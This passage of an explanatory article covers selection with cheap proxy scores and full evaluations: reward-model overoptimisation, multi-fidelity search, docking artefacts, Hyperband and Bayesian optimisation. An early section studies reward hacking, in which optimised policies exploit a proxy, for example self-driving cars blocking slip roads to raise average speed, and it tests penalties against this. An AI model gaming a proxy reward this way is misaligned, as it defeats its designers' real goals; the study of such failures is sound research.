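To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the full scores and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and a line in M only 57.1%, so these results support slow growth more clearly than they support the square root. They found each peak using the full scores, so a developer without those scores needs another way to decide when to stop.

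### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A cheap score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the full score over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower full score than the base policy achieves, so an improvement that is smaller than hoped doesn't count.

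One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The full score is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a program that optimises average speed learns to block the slip roads with self-driving cars, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrive.

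Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm a given change in behaviour can do. Let w be how many times as often a situation and action occur under the new policy as under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in full score ≥ [gain in cheap score − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

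The square root is the most the new policy could have gained from the part of the cheap score unrelated to the full score.

The formula also shows how little a correlation guarantees when we choose the best of n random candidates by cheap score, where χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If r is 0.9 and the cheap scores are normal, then with 10 candidates χ² is 4.3 and the expected full score is at least 0.71 standard deviations above average. With 100 candidates, χ² is 49 and the lower limit falls to −0.61, so the correlation no longer guarantees that the choice beats a random pick. If the full scores are also normal, the expected full score is much higher, at 1.38 standard deviations above average for 10 candidates and 2.26 for 100.

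Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the cheap score during the search. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is higher. The usual penalty for language models uses a different divergence, KL, and measures it between different distributions, those of the two policies' actions.

- It punishes rare behaviour much more. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, its contribution to the average is about 7 for the KL divergence and about 1,000 for χ².
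- It covers the situations a policy leads to as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action but eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels.

The table shows the median full score over five training runs. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on full score |
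|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone produced policies far worse than the base policy on every task. The χ² penalty prevented this, and its advantage over the KL penalty was clearest for blood glucose. For chatbot answers, the two penalties differed by less than the variation between runs. In the pandemic simulation, staying close to the base policy ruled out most of the possible improvement.

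The results for both penalties are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the best full score. A real designer might not be able to measure the full score.

### Longer lists in drug discovery

Chemists looking for new drugs use docking programs, which estimate how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit into a protein. They then make a few of the top-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory. The libraries have grown much larger, and *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of listed molecules that chemists can buy at close to 100 billion.

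The list is fixed, but a very long list causes some of the same problems as a search. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docking scores improve only with the logarithm of library size, while scoring artefacts, molecules that score well because of an error in the scoring program, take up more of the top ranks as the library grows. The blog Practical Fragments (2024) describes these artefacts as apparent winners that turn out to be completely inactive.

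Suppose one molecule in 10 million is an artefact that outscores every genuine candidate. A library of 100 million molecules contains about 10 artefacts, which take up 1% of the top 1,000 places. A library of 10 billion contains about 1,000, which fill all of those places.

Larger libraries have still given better results in experiments so far. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches for molecules that block β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. One search used a library of 99 million molecules and the other used 1.7 billion. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, was twice as high with the larger library, and the hits were more potent. The larger search also found 50 times as many inhibitors, but much of that increase came from testing 1,521 molecules instead of 44.

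*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar result. A library of 2.6 billion molecules produced more potent hits than one of 7 million, and a higher hit rate among the top-scoring molecules. This evidence is weaker because the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

Docking scores can also remain informative near the top of a large library. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search of 138 million molecules for ones that bind to the dopamine D4 receptor. The hit rate was 24%, and it fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse. A search of more than 150 million molecules for a melatonin receptor had a hit rate of 39%. Artefacts therefore don't always dominate the top scores. A few false winners also do little harm, because chemists test many molecules.

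Where artefacts are common, a second scoring method can remove many of them if it makes different errors. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with other models of how they interact with water and how strongly they bind. In tests on nine proteins with known results, this lowered the positions of high-ranking molecules that do not bind. If half of a shortlist were artefacts, and a second method rejected 90% of the artefacts and 10% of the other molecules, artefacts would make up 10% of what remained.

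## How to divide a budget between cheap and full evaluations

A chooser with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on cheap evaluations and which candidates should get a full one. Suppose a full evaluation costs 1 unit and a cheap one costs q units, so that q is the cost ratio. Scoring n candidates cheaply and fully evaluating k of them then costs nq + k. With 200 candidates, a cost ratio of 0.05 and a budget of 40 units, the cheap scores take 10 units and leave enough for 30 full evaluations.

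### Screen and re-score

The simplest method is to use those 30 evaluations on the candidates with the highest cheap scores and keep the one with the highest full score. This works if the shortlist includes at least one very good candidate. If the errors behave as in the normal model, with 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, fully evaluating just the top five reduces the expected regret from 0.25 standard deviations to less than 0.07.

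The method fails when the cheap evaluation underrates a whole family of candidates. If it takes 10 points off every design of one type, the shortlist may contain none of them, and the full scores of the other designs won't reveal the omission. The chooser can guard against this by reserving a few full evaluations for the best-scoring member of each family missing from the shortlist. A shortlist can also miss the winner when very few candidates are close to the best, as with Lee and colleagues' porous crystals.

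### Dropping candidates by a known error bound

If a cheap score is never more than z points from the full score, the chooser can safely drop some candidates without fully evaluating them. Let y be the cheap leader and x a candidate that trails it by more than 2z. Then

f(x) ≤ g(x) + z < g(y) − z ≤ f(y),

so x cannot be the true winner.

Suppose z is 3 points and the cheap scores are 80, 78, 75, 73, 70 and 66. Only the first three are within 6 points of the leader, so the chooser drops the rest. The chooser then fully evaluates the leader. If its full score is 82, the search is over, because the candidate with a cheap score of 78 can reach at most 81. If its full score is 77.5, both remaining candidates could still beat it.

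The bound z includes any shift that all candidates share, so the chooser should first subtract the average shift found in a pilot. *Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (Fiegel, Gabillon and Valko, 2020) assumes only that some increasing function of the cheap score is close to the full score. Its algorithm, Kometo, compares scores only with others from the same kind of evaluation, so a distortion that preserves the order does no harm. Kometo also does not require the size of the errors as an input. Its guarantee applies to continuous ranges of designs whose full score is reasonably smooth near the peak, not to an arbitrary list of candidates.

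Noise makes the rule stricter. Researchers study this case as multi-fidelity best-arm identification, where an "arm" is a candidate, named after the lever of a slot machine. The goal is to find the true winner with probability at least 1 − δ for the lowest total cost. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, assume that the chooser knows the largest possible systematic error of each kind of evaluation. Their algorithm repeats the cheapest evaluation on every candidate and drops a candidate once its average trails another's by at least

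2(z + B), where B = √[2σ² ln(4t²/δ′)/t].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, t is the number of repetitions, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of candidates and the number of kinds of evaluation. When more repetitions are no longer worthwhile, the algorithm moves the remaining candidates to the next, more accurate evaluation.

With ten candidates, two kinds of evaluation, z = 3, σ = 2 and δ = 5%, the required lead is 21.4 points after one repetition, 8.3 after 100 and 6.8 after 1,000. It never falls below 6, because repetition does not remove systematic error.

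The algorithm is certain to drop a candidate using the cheap evaluation only if the candidate's true score is more than 4z, or 12 points, below the best. This is because systematic errors can shrink the true gap by up to 2z, and the remaining gap must still exceed 2z. For a candidate whose true gap is Δ, the cost of dropping it is roughly proportional to q/(Δ − 4z)² with the cheap evaluation and 1/Δ² with the full one. If a full evaluation costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, dropping a candidate 20 points below the best costs 16 times as much with the full evaluation. For a candidate 13 points below the best, the full evaluation costs less because the cheap one would need so many repetitions.

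The algorithm finds the true winner with the promised probability. If the systematic errors shrink fast enough as evaluations get closer to full ones, it uses no more of the budget than a method that runs only full evaluations, apart from logarithmic factors. But cheap evaluations don't always reduce the budget needed. In the worst case, they score the best candidate too low and all the others too high by the maximum amount, and then no candidate may be far enough behind to drop.

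Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, remove the condition on costs and errors. Their algorithm's cost approaches the lowest possible as δ gets smaller. They also prove that in almost every problem, the ideal plan uses only one kind of evaluation for each candidate, though not the same kind for all of them. It is hard to calculate which kind each candidate should get, but the algorithm works without this information.

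Both methods need a bound on the error, which a pilot cannot prove. If none of 30 randomly chosen pilot candidates has an error above 3 points, then at the 95% confidence level, up to about 10% of the whole set could still have errors that large. The chooser could then drop the true winner in the first round without ever finding out.

Such a bound is unnecessary if full evaluations can correct the cheap scores directly. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) applies this to choosing the best language model on a fixed benchmark. The method predicts each model's missing results from patterns in the results so far, then corrects the predictions with real answers, as in the AIPW method for benchmark prediction. Prediction errors therefore add noise but do not systematically favour a model. A bandit algorithm chooses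 which model should answer which question next, and together these steps find the best model with fewer evaluations.

Another variation allows for cheap evaluations that improve with use. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) limits how many more cheap evaluations to try before switching to full ones. One of its tests uses a weak language model as the cheap evaluator and a program that checks correctness as the full one.

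### Successive halving

If the cheap evaluation is a shorter version of the full one, the chooser can lengthen it in stages. Successive halving originally dropped the worst half of the candidates after each stage, but many versions keep only the best third. With 81 candidates and a full training run of 81 units, the schedule is as follows.

| Round | Candidates | Units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
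| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 6,561 for training every candidate fully. If the remaining candidates can resume training instead of restarting, the total falls to 297.

The method assumes that the best candidate is in the top third at the end of every round, though not necessarily first. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes when this assumption is safe. If every loss after a given amount of training is within z of its final value, any two candidates whose final losses differ by more than 2z are already in the right order. This is the same rule as above, except that z shrinks as training gets longer. Early rounds can therefore remove candidates that are much worse than the best, but they may misorder candidates with similar final losses.

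Now suppose most candidates have a loss of about 1.2 + 1/√u after u units of training, while one slow starter has a loss of 1.0 + 2/√u.

| Units of training | Typical candidate | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.15 |
| 9 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| 27 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| 81 | 1.31 | 1.22 |

The slow starter would easily win a full run, but successive halving drops it in the first round because it comes last after one unit. Crossing learning curves caused many failures in this way in the experiments of Yan and colleagues.

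### Hedging with Hyperband

A longer first round would keep the slow starter, but the same budget would then cover fewer candidates. The right balance depends on how soon the good candidates move ahead, which the chooser usually doesn't know. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the length of the first round and the number of candidates. Each run, called a bracket, uses a new random set of candidates.

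| Bracket | First round | Later rounds | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 candidates at 1 unit | 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 | 405 |
| 2 | 27 at 3 | 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 | 324 |
| 3 | 9 at 9 | 3 at 27, 1 at 81 | 243 |
| 4 | 6 at 27 | 2 at 81 | 324 |
| 5 | 5 at 81 | None | 405 |

The last bracket is ordinary random search with full training runs. All five together use 1,701 units, about the cost of 21 full runs.

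In the example above, only the last two brackets start late enough to keep a slow starter, and together they try 11 candidates. If 10% of candidates are slow starters, there is a 69% chance that at least one is among the 11. If only one candidate in 81 is a slow starter, the chance is about 13%. Hyperband therefore protects against slow starters only if they are common.

Li and colleagues tested the same five brackets on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Across 70 trials, the second bracket was the best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to pick that bracket in advance. On three other image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. However, on two of them, repeating only the most aggressive bracket did far better than Hyperband, which wastes computation on the less aggressive brackets when early scores are reliable.

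A pilot can help choose the starting point. If the chooser saves each pilot candidate's scores throughout its full run, they can replay successive halving on those scores and check whether it would have dropped the best candidate.

### Modelling the difference

The methods so far treat each candidate separately. But if the cheap evaluation overrates one design, it probably overrates similar designs too, so a few full evaluations can help correct the scores of many candidates. Co-kriging, the combined model in Toal's tests, uses the equation

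f(x) = c·g(x) + d(x),

where c is a scaling factor and a Gaussian process predicts d(x), the remaining difference. The model assumes that c is the same everywhere and that similar designs have similar differences.

Suppose c is 1 and, before any full evaluation, the difference d has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Design P has a cheap score of 80 and a full score of 76, so its difference is −4. Design Q is similar to P, and their differences have a correlation of 0.8, so the predicted difference for Q is 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2. The standard deviation of Q's difference falls to 5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 3. Design R is unrelated to P, so the model still predicts that R's full score will equal its cheap score.

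| Design | Cheap score | Predicted full score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 79 | 75.8 | 3 |
| R | 77 | 77.0 | 5 |

Screen and re-score would evaluate Q next because it has the higher cheap score. Bayesian optimisation uses the model's predictions instead, with a formula called an acquisition function. A common one is the expected improvement over the best full score so far, f_best:

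(μ − f_best)·Φ(u) + s·φ(u), with u = (μ − f_best)/s,

where μ is the predicted full score and s its standard deviation. With f_best = 76, the expected improvement is 1.1 points for Q and 2.5 for R, so R gets the next full evaluation. The chooser then refits the model with the new score and repeats the calculation.

A multi-fidelity search also has to choose between a cheap and a full evaluation at each step. It usually picks the one with the higher expected benefit per unit of cost. A cheap evaluation cannot directly improve the best full score, so many methods define benefit as how much an evaluation is expected to reveal about the highest possible full score. If a cheap evaluation costs a tenth as much as a full one, the search prefers it when it is expected to reveal more than a tenth as much.

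Co-kriging works best when the scores change smoothly. On a smooth test function of two variables, Lee and colleagues found a final regret of 0.07 with a Gaussian process and 0.43 with the best neural-network method. On molecules, where small changes in structure can have large effects, the neural networks did better. With more than about 66 evaluations, they also took less computation to fit, because the computation for an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of evaluations.

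Exploring uncertain candidates doesn't always help. In the search for porous crystals, one neural-network method had a regret of 0.88 when it evaluated the candidates with the best predicted scores, and 6.13 when it also favoured uncertain ones. But on two other molecular tasks, Thompson sampling, an exploration method that ranks candidates by a random draw from the model's predictions, beat choosing the best predicted scores with all eleven neural-network methods.

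A model can also decide which pairs of candidates need a more expensive comparison. Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, use a cheap ranker for most pairs and send a pair to a better ranker if the result is uncertain and the size of the difference is poorly known. In simulated drug searches, their method found half of the ten best molecules in about 15% fewer rounds of experiments than a ranking method that did not choose pairs this way. The better ranker was artificial. It was right 75% of the time and its mistakes were random, so the test does not cover systematic error.

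### When mixing pays

Mixing cheap and full evaluations can save a lot if the cheap ones are accurate and cost much less. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, compared mixed searches with searches that used only full evaluations. They measured how much less a mixed search cost to reach 90% of the regret reduction that the full-only search achieved. The table shows the largest saving among the acquisition functions they tried.

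| Problem | Cost ratio | R² | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin test function | 0.1 | Above 0.9 | 57% |
| Branin, worse cheap source | 0.5 | Below 0.75 | 23% |
| Park test function | 0.1 | Above 0.9 | 38% |
| Park, worse cheap source | 0.5 | Below 0.75 | −44% |
| Porous crystals | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 0.1 | 0.88 | 45% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
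| Polarizability, worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 13% |

A negative saving means that mixing cost more. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest a mixed search if the cost ratio is below 0.2 and R² is above 0.75, but they call these soft thresholds. The thresholds are based on the two test functions, and all three real tasks meet them.

The savings also depend on the 90% target. On the test functions, mixing found good candidates sooner than full evaluations alone but was slower to find the very best, so it used more of the budget when the search had to match the full-only result completely. For polarizability, an elaborate search may be unnecessary, because a plain screen did almost as well in Lee and colleagues' tests.

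The two studies got different results on the porous crystals. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' mixed search found the best crystal, while Lee and colleagues' search ended with a regret of 6.55, despite using the same kind of Gaussian process, the same crystals and the same budget. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues used a fixed schedule of 15 cheap evaluations for each full one, while Sabanza-Gil and colleagues let the search algorithm set the mix. Small differences in set-up can matter as much as the choice of method.

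### A safeguard against bad cheap sources

A model can in principle learn to ignore a useless cheap source, but it may waste much of the budget first. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) tested searches for the maximum of a function of six variables. Alongside full evaluations, each search could use one cheap source, either a somewhat inaccurate version of the function or an unrelated function, at a fifth of the full cost. The inaccurate version made the search faster. With the unrelated function, the search never reached regret as low as a search that used only full evaluations. It still made 58% of its evaluations on the unrelated function, close to the 62% made on the inaccurate version when that was the cheap source.

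Their safeguard keeps track of which candidate a full-only search would evaluate next. It allows a cheap evaluation only under two conditions:

- The combined model can already predict that candidate's full score accurately enough.
- The cheap evaluation is expected to reveal enough about the highest full score for its cost.

Otherwise, the search fully evaluates the candidate. When it allows a cheap evaluation, it adds the combined model's prediction to the full-only model's data, as if the prediction were a measured full score.

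With the safeguard, only 9% of evaluations were on the unrelated function, and the result stayed close to that of the full-only search. Mikkola and colleagues prove that the regret will probably be close to that of a full-only search if the accuracy requirement is strict enough. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process describes both functions correctly, so the guarantee can fail if the model is badly wrong. A stricter requirement also reduces the benefit of a good cheap source.

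### Equal budgets on genetic circuits

Flynn compared simple ways of dividing a budget in 360 cases, which differed in gate library, circuit type, full evaluation and budget. The mixed rule spent 34% of the budget on full evaluations of the designs with the highest cheap scores. The table shows the mean excess regret, which is the amount by which normalised regret exceeded the lowest achievable in each case.

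| Full evaluation | Cheap only | 34% on re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cytometry quality | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Separation of "on" and "off" states | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Growth burden | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response time | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| All cases | 0.305 | 0.016 |

Using only full evaluations gave a mean excess regret of 0.034 over all cases. The mixed rule beat the cheap-only rule in 330 of the 360 cases. It beat the full-only rule in 161 cases, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its mean regret must be lower because its wins were larger than its losses. Flynn chose the 34% share on the same data, so the result is somewhat optimistic. It is still good evidence for some re-scoring, but not for that exact share.

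A rule that first estimated the correlation between the cheap and full scores did no better, with a mean excess regret of 0.017. In 63 of the 360 cases, a larger sample made the rule converge on the wrong decision. When the budget was small, estimating the correlation could also use far more than the entire budget.

In a separate test, search programs had a fixed amount of computing time, and the best way to divide it depended heavily on how much longer the full simulation took than the cheap one. For a yeast library, simulating growth burden takes only 2.2 times as long as the cheap simulation. A search that used only the full simulator closed 94% of the gap between the cheap winner and the true winner, and every schedule that mixed the two simulators did worse. Simulating cytometry quality takes 67 times as long as the cheap simulation, so the same budget allowed only about 32 full evaluations,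 and the full-only search returned designs much worse than the cheap winner.

Correcting the cheap score had mixed results. With 64 full evaluations to learn the correction for growth burden, the search closed 77% of the gap for the yeast library, but for a library from the bacterium *E. coli*, the search returned designs worse than the cheap winner. For cytometry quality, the 64 evaluations alone would have used twice the whole budget.

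Flynn also tested successive halving, Hyperband and four adaptive methods, including an approximate version of Mikkola and colleagues' safeguard. With budgets of at least 128 full evaluations, the best adaptive method and the best simple one had equal normalised regret in five of nine comparisons and differed by at most 0.106 in the rest. Flynn reimplemented the adaptive methods, so the original programs might do better. Still, these results give little reason to start with an elaborate method if a simple one fits the problem.

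### Choosing a method

The regret in a pilot, the cost ratio and the number of candidates are usually enough to choose a starting point.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The budget covers a full evaluation of every candidate | Skip the cheap evaluation |
| A full evaluation costs only two or three times as much as a cheap one | Spend most of the budget on full evaluations |
| Screening regret in the pilot is acceptable with an affordable shortlist | Screen and re-score |
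| The cheap evaluation is an early stage of the full one, and the best pilot candidates do well early | Successive halving |
| The same, but some of the best pilot candidates start slowly | Hyperband, or a longer first round |
| Screening regret is high, but similar candidates have similar errors | Model the difference, with a safeguard |
| The cheap evaluation chooses no better than chance in the pilot | Use only full evaluations |

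With 200 candidates, a cost ratio of 0.05 and a budget of 40 units, a chooser could spend 10 units on cheap scores, 12 on fully evaluating a random pilot, 15 on the candidates with the best cheap scores and 3 on final checks. The pilot is also part of the search, because a pilot candidate can win. Shortlisting 15 of 200 candidates is roughly proportional to picking the top one in a pilot of 12. If the pilot candidate with the best cheap score has an unacceptable regret, a shortlist of 15 is probably too small, and the chooser should consider a larger budget or a different method.

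If there are 10,000 candidates, scoring them all cheaply would use 500 units. The chooser could instead score a random 400 for 20 units and fully evaluate the top 20. But in the normal model, the best of a random 400 is on average 0.9 standard deviations worse than the best of all 10,000, so it may be worth adding an even cheaper first screen.

Whatever the method, the winner should get a fresh full evaluation, because the optimiser's curse also applies to noisy full scores. For a training run, this means a new seed and, if possible, new test questions. A deterministic simulator gives the same score every time, so the equivalent for a genetic circuit is to build it and measure it in the laboratory.
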